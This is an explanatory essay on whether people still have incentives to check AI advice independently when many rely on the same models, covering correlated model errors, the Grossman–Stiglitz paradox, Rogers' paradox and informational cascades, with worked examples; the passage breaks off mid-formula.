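# Incentives for Independent Judgment When AI Advice Is Cheap and Widely Used

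## Why might nobody check what everyone relies on?

AI advice is an answer, forecast or recommendation from an AI model that a person can follow or override. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction gets AI advice, and so does a farmer whose app proposes a fertilizer dose. Following the advice usually takes less effort than investigating, and the advice is often better than the person's own conclusion would have been. But a few models serve a very large number of people. A shared error occurs when one widely used model makes a mistake, or several similar models make the same one, and it affects many people's decisions at once. To expose it, someone has to spend their own time or money gathering evidence that doesn't come from the model, while nearly all of the benefit goes to others. Economists studied versions of the question of whether anyone still has an incentive to do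 this long before language models existed.

### Twenty mistakes or a thousand

If a thousand people each work out the answer to the same yes-or-no question independently, with a 2% chance of error, about 20 get it wrong and the other 980 contradict them. If they all copy one source with the same error rate, they are all right on 98 questions in 100 and all wrong on the other two. Both cases average 20 mistakes per question. But when people answer independently, the majority can outvote the errors, and the disagreement gives them a reason to investigate. When they all copy the source, they agree even if it is wrong, so they don't have that reason to check.

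A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. Suppose n people give estimates, every estimate has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they move in lockstep). The average of the n estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Equating the two and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

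n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand opinions count as a thousand independent ones when r = 0, 91 when r = 0.01, about ten when r = 0.1, two when r = 0.5, and one when r = 1. As n grows, the equivalent number of independent opinions approaches 1/r, so past a certain point recruiting more people adds almost nothing.

If losses simply add up across people, a thousand people who copy one source lose no more on average than a thousand who judge separately with the same error rate, and they lose less if the source is more accurate than their own judgment. Shared errors therefore need some further mechanism to do more harm than scattered ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models one for farms, where the errors of a widely adopted model add up in the environmental side effects. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises another,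 described by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in 2021, in which welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt one algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each of them has. The mechanism that matters for checking is that once everyone follows the source, nobody holds the evidence that would show it to be wrong.

### The fifty-dollar check

Take a model whose advice is wrong in 2% of cases, and suppose an error costs the user who acts on it $1,000. For $50 the user can make an independent check, which means gathering evidence by a route that does not pass through the advice under test: a laboratory measurement, say, or an hour with the original documents. The check catches half of the errors. Its private value, what the person who checks expects to gain before subtracting the cost, is

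0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10.

A sensible user won't spend $50 on an independent check that gains them only $10. They will choose deference, which means acting on AI advice without checking it independently, and so will every other user in the same position.

Suppose 10,000 users face the same question, and so the same possible error, and a correction would reach them all. The social value of one check, meaning the total expected gain to all users, is 10,000 × $10 = $100,000. Still, nobody checks, because a user acting alone would pay $50 for an expected gain of $10. Split evenly among all users, the cost would be half a cent each, and even five users could break even by sharing it.

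The result depends on users sharing the same error. If the 10,000 users had unrelated questions, a check on one answer would help no one else. Checking all of them would cost $500,000 and save $100,000, so it would be better for everyone to defer to the AI. The correction also has to reach enough users. If only three others ever heard of it, the check would be worth $40 in total, less than the $50 it costs.

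A correction that anyone can read is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves as much for the next and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. Public goods invite free-riding, which here means using information that others gathered while gathering none oneself. In the example so far, nobody checks, so nobody can free-ride. If an error instead cost $10,000, a check would be worth $100 to each user. Each would then check if alone, but would prefer that one of the other 9,999 did it. An MIT summary of a 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar gives an everyday example. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains mainly from repairing their own system, while writing up the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps strangers.

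There is a much cheaper thing to do than spend $50, which is to put the question to a second model. Whether that works depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out the arithmetic. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

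p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both error rates are 2% and r = 0, the second model repeats only 2% of the first one's errors, and disagreement exposes the rest. If r = 0.5, it repeats 51% of them. A user who consults both models and can settle their disagreements for free then faces an undetected error rate of about 1%. This lowers the private value of the $50 check from $10 to roughly $5, and the remaining errors are ones that comparing the two models cannot reveal. Comparing them is still worthwhile, but it further weakens the user's incentive to pay for the $50 check.

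### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Most later work starts from the measurements in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the comparison covers only questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they picked the same wrong option. They did so 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face data, where it would give 13%. Models that shared a developer or architecture tended to make the same mistakes more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came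 from different companies.

Newer studies directly estimate the formula's r, which is different from the rate of agreement on wrong answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families (each one developer's line of models) judge whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 items, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The mean correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People also share errors, but less so. By a rougher estimate, ten annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, depending on the data set.

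The correlations vary considerably by task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found mean correlations of 0.53 on competition mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on graduate-level multiple-choice science. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that had to establish how prediction-market questions had turned out. A majority vote among them gained about one percentage point, compared with roughly nine if the models had been independent. On rough numerical estimation, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different small models and 0.91 between repeated answers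 from the same model. These last two figures apply most directly to the 10,000 users, who would have the equivalent of about 1.1 independent opinions between them if they all asked one model, and 1.7 if each could ask a different one.

Forecasting produces the highest correlations, but these deserve some suspicion. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77; Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, kept a live ledger of daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks and found a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. But an event that surprises one sensible forecaster tends to surprise the others,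 which raises the correlation even if they share no flaw. Zhang's models also all said "Buy" on about 96% of the occasions when all three made a call, so they were bound to be right or wrong together almost every time. One person's ledger of 24 stocks is thin evidence, though it is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is.

Chen also proves that no pairwise figure, including correlation, can show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter, just as independent models would be. All three might then fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen therefore counted the shared failures directly and found that every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems and 5 of 63 programming problems, but on none of 130 multiple-choice science questions. The multiple-choice format made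 the models look better. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, all the models failed on ten.

When several models all get a question wrong, they may give different wrong answers, and a user who compares them will see that there is a problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counts how often four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 530 mathematics problems. It was recorded on six of 198 science problems, but in two of those the models' answer was correct and had been misgraded. In one of the remaining four, every model gave a reaction's enthalpy per mole, while the answer key required it per gram. The models shared a convention that no amount of polling them would have revealed.

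Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on each model's own error rate. These figures come from judgments read off the models' internal activations, and with a different way of reading them, the share rose slightly. Choosing models by how their responses differ helps somewhat more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models whose responses differed most in structure. Majority votes in those groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than in groups of equal ability.

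### What the measurements leave open

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Raghavan and Garg (2026), the last of whom also worked on the 2025 measurements, object that models are "correlated" only relative to a baseline that the analyst chooses. They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for each question's difficulty, which they inferred from the models' answers. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned negative. But this adjustment can remove too much. When they fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, it treated those models' shared blind spots as hard questions, and the correlation returned as they added more varied models. They conclude that some real similarity remains in the Hugging Face data, but they cannot tell whether the correlation on Helm reflects shared blind spots or hard questions.

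Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall from independent voting, so many of the questions were hard for models in particular. When every model gets a question wrong, the 10,000 users are misled whatever the reason. But the reason matters to the person thinking of spending $50 on a check, because the check may also fail if the question is hard for everyone.

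How far these results carry over to real use is mostly unknown. Benchmark questions have fixed wording and known answers, while users phrase things in their own way, supply their own documents and increasingly give the job to a model that can search and run tools. Tieman and Markou leave that last setting to future work. A 5% all-wrong rate on hard benchmark questions also can't be applied to everyday ones. Some of the models are now old, especially those Spiro tested.

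Correlated models do not necessarily lead to correlated decisions, because people can ignore the advice. Spiro looked for the influence of AI advice in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After allowing for the crowd's general movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were more accurate than all three. These studies do not measure the other quantities in the $50 example (how many users face the same question, what an error costs them, and how far a correction spreads).

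### What could pay for a check

The gap between $10 and $50 remains until something raises the private value of checking or lowers its cost. Better decisions may be enough of a reward when stakes are high or the advice is poor. A trader can profit from being right while others are wrong, but the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, an argument that prices cannot reveal everything that is costly to find out, limits how widely that can work. Professionals may earn a reputation for catching errors, though they may also come to be seen as difficult. Scientists get credit for discoveries. Anyone who wants the evidence can also pay for it directly, if they can tell a real check from a copied answer.

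## Does the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox apply to AI advice?

The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox applies only partly to AI advice. A trader who learns that everyone else has misjudged a company can profit by buying or selling its shares before they find out. Few other kinds of independent evidence pay so directly, and the gain is larger when fewer people have looked. But the trade moves the price, and others can infer part of what the trader knows from the price without paying for it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, analyzes how this affects the incentive to gather information. Most people who follow AI advice, by contrast, do not profit from each other's mistakes, and what a user finds out does not automatically enter the advice.

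### The 1980 model

The market has a safe asset with a fixed return (take it as 1 for simplicity) and a risky asset that returns

u = θ + ε.

A trader who pays a cost c observes θ before trading. Nobody can observe ε. θ and ε are independent and normally distributed. All traders start out identical, and a share λ, the informed traders, choose to pay. The uninformed traders see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices and returns move together.

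At price P, an informed trader demands (θ − P)/(aσ²_ε) units of the risky asset, where a measures risk aversion and σ²_ε is the variance of ε. Informed traders buy more when θ is higher relative to the price, and they take larger positions when they are less risk-averse. Uninformed traders follow the same rule, but they replace θ with their best guess of u given the price, and σ²_ε with the variance of u given the price, which is larger. The price settles where total demand equals the supply of x units per trader.

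If x never changed, the uninformed could read θ straight off the price. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore let x vary at random and keep it hidden. A high price may then mean good news or merely a shortage of the asset, and watching the price is as informative as watching

w = θ − (aσ²_ε/λ)(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average supply. This is θ plus noise. The noise shrinks as λ grows, because more traders are responding to θ.

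That leaves λ itself. As long as informed traders do better than uninformed ones after paying c, more people pay. This erodes their advantage in two ways: the price reveals more, and fewer uninformed traders remain to profit from. The share stops changing when both groups have the same expected utility, which happens when

e^(ac) × √(Var(u|θ)/Var(u|P)) = 1.

The first factor reflects the cost of the information. The second compares the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows θ with the uncertainty for someone who knows only the price. Let n = σ²_θ/σ²_ε measure the quality of the information, and let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ, so that 0 means the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 means it reveals everything. The uninformed trader's variance is then 1 + n(1 − ρ²) times the informed trader's, and the condition becomes

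1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

With a = 1, c = 0.1 and n = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.22, so ρ² is about 0.78. The price reveals 78% of the variation in θ, and the remaining 22% makes it worth paying c. At half the cost, ρ² would be 0.89, and at twice the cost it would be 0.51. No one pays once c passes about 0.35.

So the model predicts partly efficient prices and a lasting group of informed traders. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they were trying to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it." The informed group can be small. Suppose θ and ε both have a standard deviation of 1. Then 19% of traders are informed if the standard deviation of supply is 0.1, and 38% are if it is 0.2. In both cases ρ² is 0.78, because more noise hides the informed traders better, which attracts more of them until the price reveals as much as before. So when few people check something, the others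 can still be well informed.

### Why the model needs noise

Without noise, the price reveals θ exactly if any traders are informed. Each informed trader could then save c, read θ off the price and trade just as well, so they all want to stop paying. But if nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and a trader who paid c could do better than the rest. (This requires e^(ac) to be less than √(1 + n). In the example, the two sides are 1.11 and 1.41.) The paradox is that no share of informed traders, from none to all, can last.

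The paradox depends on special assumptions. The 1980 model has infinitely many traders, each too small to affect the price. *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler, 2005) shows that with a finite number of investors, some may still pay for information even if the price reveals all of it. The 1980 model also assumes that all traders value the asset alike. In *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014), traders value the asset differently, and the incentive to acquire information survives as long as their valuations are not too correlated.

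Many users of AI advice resemble the traders in Vives's market. Even good general advice does not include a particular patient's blood test, so that patient's doctor has a reason to order one, but the result does little for anyone else's patients. The incentive problem remains for the part of the question that all doctors have in common, where shared errors arise.

### Prices and AI advice compared

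Like a market price, AI advice draws on what many other people know, and anyone can consult it cheaply. The other parts of the Grossman–Stiglitz model also have rough counterparts in the use of AI advice.

| In the market | With AI advice |
|---|---|
| θ, which a trader can observe at cost c | The evidence that an independent check would turn up |
| ε | What no check could reveal in advance |
| The price | The AI advice |
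| An informed trader | A person who makes an independent check |
| An uninformed trader | A person who defers |
| Random supply (the noise) | Errors, gaps and outdated material that keep the advice from reflecting all that checkers know |

Noise preserves the incentive to check, because checkers would gain nothing if the advice always contained everything they knew. Traders in the 1980 model know exactly how noisy the price is and allow for it, but users may not know how often AI advice is wrong. If they overestimate its reliability, they will check less than the equal-utility condition implies.

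### Who gains when others are wrong

The comparison fails more seriously because the payoffs differ. A trader who buys an underpriced share gains because the seller has misjudged it. This is a rival payoff, a reward that is larger when others are wrong. A doctor who rejects mistaken AI advice and treats a patient correctly gains nothing extra when other doctors follow that advice.

The 10,000 users who could each pay $50 for a check had non-rival payoffs, so the check was worth $10 to each of them whether or not the others deferred. Suppose they instead enter a contest with a $10,000 prize, split equally among everyone who answers correctly. When the AI is right, each entrant gets $1, whether or not they checked. In the 1% of cases where the AI is wrong and a check reveals it, a lone checker takes the whole prize, so the check is worth $100 on average, twice its cost. If a second person checks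 and finds the same errors, both expect $50 and break even. A third would lose money. So two people check and 9,998 defer. If one of the two stopped checking, someone else would have a reason to start.

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, treat the question more generally. In their model, each person chooses an action and wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − r)(own action − truth)² + r(own action − average action)².

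If r = 0, people benefit only from being close to the truth. If r is negative, they also benefit from differing from the crowd, and if r is positive, from resembling it. Hellwig and Veldkamp prove that as more people acquire information, its value to the next person falls when r is negative, stays the same when r = 0 and rises when r is positive.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Let everyone start from the same AI advice, whose error has variance V, and let a check reveal the truth exactly. If a share λ of people check, the value of checking works out at

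V × ((1 − r)/(1 − rλ))².

When everyone else defers, the reward for dissent is 4V for r = −1, V for r = 0 and V/4 for r = 0.5. When everyone else checks, it is V in all three cases. Wider deference therefore raises the reward if payoffs are rival, lowers it if people gain by agreeing with each other, as they may when their reputations are at stake, and leaves it unchanged if neither is true. Hellwig and Veldkamp point out that this also gives a new reading of the 1980 result, in which investors who don't want to buy what everyone else is buying have less use for the information others have, even apart from what the price reveals.

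### How well rivalry works in practice

Stock markets have rival payoffs, as prediction markets do by design, so they should be a favorable case. Even there, investors seem to make up for other people's inattention only partly. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, studied institutional investors in the United States during the growth of passive investing, in which funds hold a whole index without judging individual companies. When the investors around them traded less aggressively, institutions traded more aggressively, but this offset only two-thirds of the initial change. However, the study measured how aggressively investors trade, not how much research they do.

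Widespread use of AI can also reduce the profits it creates. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026), as summarized in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), show that GPT-4 could predict stock returns from news about individual firms, but that returns became less predictable as more people adopted language models. Investors might then turn to evidence that the models don't have, such as what they learn by visiting a supplier.

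Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, gives a reason to doubt that they will make full use of it. Investors in this model have some private information and also use AI to analyze public records. How strongly they trade on a private clue depends on

β/(γv),

where β is how far the clue shifts their forecast, γ is their aversion to risk and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI analysis leaves less for the clue to explain, which lowers β. It also lowers v, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the first effect wins when the better AI first enters the market. In a numerical example, the precision with which prices reveal private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 at that point, and to 2.07 once investors had retrained their algorithms on the new prices.

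The same prices became more useful to investors with weaker tools, who could pick up some of the AI's analysis from the prices. As the stronger AI spread in simulated markets with neural networks, the improvement in forecasts from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a limited observer and shrank by 6.8% for an advanced one. The benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI fell by 44%. This is close to the Grossman–Stiglitz mechanism, except that investors stop paying for computation rather than information.

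Shimao also gave language models the same financial data and a hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. In 50 cases that included past stock returns, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6% less to the estimate than the older GPT-5.2 did. These results don't directly measure the incentive to find private information, because Shimao's investors are given their clues. Still, a clue that changes their trades less is probably worth less to them.

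A rival payoff can also be much larger than the benefit to society. *The Market Is the Reward* cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 point that trading early on information that will come out anyway can be very profitable while doing little for society. Rival payoffs also give people a reason to keep quiet. This matters less in a market, because trading moves the price. But the two checkers in the contest can collect the prize without telling anyone, and the other 9,998 entrants will follow the wrong advice until someone announces the answer.

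### When the advice does not absorb what people find

A pharmacist who reads the original study and overrides a chatbot does not change the answer the next pharmacist gets from it. The correction can affect later answers only if someone publishes or reports it and the developer trains the model on it or gives the model access to it.

If the correction never gets that far, payoffs are non-rival, meaning that one person's check does not reduce the value of the next person's. The paradox then does not arise, but nothing pushes the group towards having at least a few checkers, as the paradox would, so the error can last indefinitely.

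If corrections do get into the advice, each one makes further checking less worthwhile. Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, analyze a similar process without a market or rival payoffs. In their model, successive generations of people try to predict a quantity. They decide how much private evidence to gather and how much to rely on public information, which is a noisy average of past predictions. The public information improves without limit only if the marginal cost of private evidence starts at zero.

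To see why, suppose people want to minimize their expected squared error, and let τ be the precision of the public information (one divided by the variance of its error). A small amount of private evidence then reduces the expected squared error by about 1/τ² per unit of added precision. If a unit costs 0.01, people stop gathering evidence once τ reaches 10, because any more would cost them more than it is worth to them. They don't take into account the benefit to later generations. Burguet and Vives find that as the weight on future generations approaches the weight on the present one, the socially best level of precision grows without bound, while the level people actually reach does not.

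This assumes that the quantity stays the same. If it changes, advice that isn't updated with new evidence becomes less accurate, and checking it becomes more valuable. The $50 check would pay for itself at an error rate of 10%, so users would start checking again only once the advice was wrong five times as often as at the original 2%. Rogers' paradox, from research on copying, concerns a similar outcome.

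### When AI absorbs the news

Journalism comes closer to the 1980 model in one respect, because AI models do absorb what reporters publish. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025), news producers earn advertising money from people who visit them. AI intermediaries answer questions using the producers' articles and take over a share z of people's attention. If producers publish only true information, they create

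((1 − z)v/k)^p

of it per period, where v is the value of new information, k reflects the cost of producing it and p is a positive constant. This adds to a stock Q, while a fraction δ of the stock goes out of date.

A rise in z always reduces the stock. AI also makes information easier to process and pass on, which has an ambiguous effect on the stock because it lowers the cost of reporting but also reduces the value of having news before others do. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock to a pie and the efficiency of transmission to the share of it that each person gets. Better AI enlarges everyone's share at once, but the pie may then slowly shrink, so people can end up better or worse informed than before.

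The decline can be abrupt. With the parameters used for the paper's diagrams (p = 1, δ = 0.75, v/k = Q³e^(−0.6Q)), the stock settles at about 6.2 when z = 0.2 and about 5.0 when z = 0.4. Once z passes roughly 0.5, no positive stock can sustain itself, and the stock falls from about 3.3 to zero. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this an information collapse. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the threshold is not an estimate for any real news industry.

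More reliable AI can bring the collapse closer. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that AI models make enough mistakes that people still go to the original sources. As the models improve and learn to check sources themselves, fewer people need to, and producers lose the visits that pay for their reporting. In the extreme case, where AI is fully reliable and everyone gets their information through it, nobody has a reason to produce new information. In a later article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), the two write that AI can destroy the incentives to produce reporting even if it isn't good enough to replace reporters.

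When producers can also publish lies, the outcome depends on how cheap lies are to produce and how many readers can recognize them. If 60% of readers can recognize lies and everyone values new information equally, then with the paper's parameters, nobody publishes lies when lies cost half as much to produce as the truth. When they cost 30% as much, lies make up 59% of new content. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI lowers the cost of producing lies more than the cost of producing truth. In the interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz says that society already has such a mix of truth and lies.

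The paper presents its result as a counterpart of the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, in which traders lose the advantage of using information when the price reveals it. News producers instead lose the income they earn from sharing information, because AI shares it for them, and they have no trading profit to fall back on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a related loss in which the knowledge comes from users' own effort. The news model also leaves out subscriptions and the value of a good reputation, both of which could soften the decline. Payments from AI companies could also soften it. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments ...*, notes that OpenAI has a content deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*.

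Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, agrees that AI's mistakes offer less protection as accuracy improves, but asks how large the effects are. AI intermediaries can bring producers new readers as well as take them away, and Li wants a threshold that shows which effect is larger. Without at least rough estimates of the parameters, readers can't tell which mechanisms matter. Li also suggests letting people choose whether to pay for verification. The model fixes the share of readers who can recognize lies, so it cannot show whether better AI would lead more or fewer people to check.

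Li's other main objection is that news differs from the rest of knowledge. Advertising pays for much of the news, while patents, licenses, subscriptions and grants pay for much of research. A scientist doesn't lose a grant because readers get the findings from a chatbot. That protection could weaken if AI became the usual way to reach research and licenses or subscriptions brought in less as a result, leaving research with much the same problem as news.

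## If people can copy, who still checks?

Usually a minority of people still check, and often fewer than would be best for everyone. A person who defers to AI advice is copying, because they act on what others have found out and avoid the effort of investigating for themselves. In a changing world, copied answers go out of date until it becomes worthwhile for some people to investigate again. If the right answer never changes, checking can stop after the first person. If one published check would settle a question for everybody, each person may wait for someone else to do it.

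### Rogers' paradox

In the 1980s many researchers assumed that if a species had evolved the ability to learn from others, that ability must make its members better off on average. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, to show that this doesn't follow.

A snerdwump's environment is in one of two states, and a different behavior suits each. The right behavior gains the animal b, and the wrong one loses it b. Some snerdwumps learn individually. They always find the right behavior, but the effort uses up a share c of the gain, which leaves b(1 − c). Others copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment is reset, after which either state is equally likely. If a share p of the population copies, a copier gains on average

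b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

Every copied behavior goes back through a chain of copiers to an animal that learned it individually. With more copiers, the chains get longer, and the environment is more likely to have changed since that animal learned the behavior.

If c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, individual learners gain 0.5b and the first copier among them gains 0.9b, so copying spreads. In Rogers' model it spreads by natural selection, but it would also spread if people switched to whatever works better. A copier's gain falls to 0.82b when half the population copies, and to 0.5b when 89% does. Copying then stops spreading, because it is no better than learning individually. Everyone now gains 0.5b, the same as before anyone could copy, which is known as Rogers' paradox.

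11% of the population still checks, for their own benefit, because copying has become unreliable enough to make learning worth the effort. At any given time, 22% of the population is now wrong, whereas everyone behaved correctly when they all learned individually. The effort that copiers save exactly offsets what they lose through their mistakes.

When copying is free, copiers end up wrong with probability c/2, where c is the cost of learning individually, however fast the world changes. If c is 0.5, they are wrong 25% of the time even when the world rarely changes (u = 0.01) and only 1% of the population learns individually. If c then falls to 0.1, the share of learners rises to 9% and the copiers' error rate drops to 5%. If users of AI advice behave similarly, lowering the cost of checking would reduce the error rate they end up with, while a more stable world would mostly reduce the number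 of people who check.

The population could do better if more people learned individually. With c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the average gain would peak at about 0.67b if 39% did. But copiers would then gain 0.78b and learners only 0.5b, so learners would switch to copying until the share of learners fell back to 11%. This free-riding eliminates the whole benefit that copying could have brought.

Rogers listed several simplifications that might explain why human culture seems to do better than snerdwump culture. Snerdwumps do not prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviors. Those that learn individually start from scratch, so knowledge never accumulates. They also decide whether to copy without considering how good the available information is.

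### When the source is an AI

Consulting an AI differs from copying one person because the model has learned from many people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents who can consult such a model in a world where the best behavior changes with probability 1% at each time step. Agents with the right behavior survive each step with probability 93%, and the others with probability 85%. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. Learning individually works 66% of the time, but a 5% penalty reduces its effective success rate to 62.7%. Consulting the AI carries no penalty. After each step, the AI is reset to match the population, so if 58% of agents have the right behavior, the AI passes it on 58% of the time.

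In the long run, about 58% of agents have the right behavior, whether they can only learn individually, can copy each other, or can copy the AI. The share stays the same when copying other agents becomes harder or less reliable, which makes the AI relatively more attractive. An AI that mirrors the population is, on average, exactly as good a source as an agent picked at random.

An AI that reported the most common behavior would do better as long as the world stayed the same, because 58% is a majority. But when the best behavior changed, nearly everyone would be wrong at first. The AI would keep recommending the old behavior until enough agents had found the new one on their own.

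Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies, including making the AI unavailable whenever it was likely to do worse than individual learning. Agents relied on the AI much less, but the long-run level stayed the same. Choosing the better source in advance helps the person who chooses, but not the population as a whole.

The long-run level did rise when agents looked at the AI's answer first and learned individually if it didn't work. This held at all three rates of change tested (1%, 10% and 50% per step), though the gain was smaller when the world changed very fast. When agents learned this way, updating the AI more often helped only up to a point, and updating it too rarely did real harm, especially in a fast-changing world.

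The population's knowledge also rose substantially when the AI could investigate the world directly, using few resources and with a high success rate. Models that search the web or run code are closer to this kind of AI than to one that only copies people. But if the AI investigated often and badly, the population knew less, unless its members were already checking whether the answers worked.

In a final variant, each use of the AI reduced an agent's own ability to learn by a tenth. The population then settled at a lower level than it had reached by checking the AI's answers. When agents could also learn from each other, which took more resources, they gradually moved away from the AI and kept the higher level. Collins and colleagues warn against treating such simple simulations as more than an aid to intuition, so the unchanged 58% is not a forecast for any real population.

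### Copying first and checking when it fails

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) had already proposed the successful remedy in *Critical social learning*, as a solution to Rogers' paradox. Individuals copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied solution proves unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, no other strategy in their model can displace it, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying uses far more resources than individual learning.

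In the AI simulation, copying succeeds about 58% of the time and individual learning 62.7%. Someone who tries both fails only when both fail, which happens about 16% of the time (0.42 × 0.373). As more people try both, the population improves, and so does an AI that mirrors it.

The calculation assumes that people can tell when the copied answer has failed. If they noticed only half of the failures, the first person to try this strategy would succeed 71% of the time instead of 84%. If they noticed none, they would be ordinary copiers. People notice some bad advice quickly, such as a suggested line of code that doesn't run. But a wrong answer about a drug interaction may harm a patient without anyone connecting the harm to the advice. Selective copying therefore works best against errors that users would have noticed anyway, and does little about shared errors that look like correct answers.

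*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports another solution, in simulations with a baseline equilibrium of 0.578. Agents could learn from several AI systems, including one that reflected everybody and one that reflected only those who had learned individually in the previous step. A procedure for choosing among the sources greatly improved the population's performance. An AI that learns only from people who have checked is an attractive source, but building one outside a simulation would require knowing who had checked and who had copied.

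### Informational cascades

Rogers's population always keeps some individual learners because its world changes. Now suppose the right answer is fixed and people decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, retells an example from a 1992 paper by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. A hundred people are choosing between restaurants A and B. They all know that there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each has also received a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A is first in line.

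1. The first person goes to A.
2. The second infers that the first had a tip for A. This cancels the second person's own tip for B, so the 51% decides the matter, and the second person goes to A too.
3. The third realizes that the second would have gone to A with either tip, so that choice reveals nothing. The third is in the same position as the second and also goes to A.

Everyone else follows for the same reason, so all 100 eat at A, even though their combined tips show almost conclusively that B is better. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally follow those before them whatever their own evidence indicates. People may also copy to fit in or protect a reputation, but nobody in this line has those motives.

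Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this goes wrong. In their basic version, people decide whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person's evidence is right with probability p, and anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin. The probability that the line ends up in the wrong cascade is

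(2 − p)(1 − p)/(2(1 − p + p²)).

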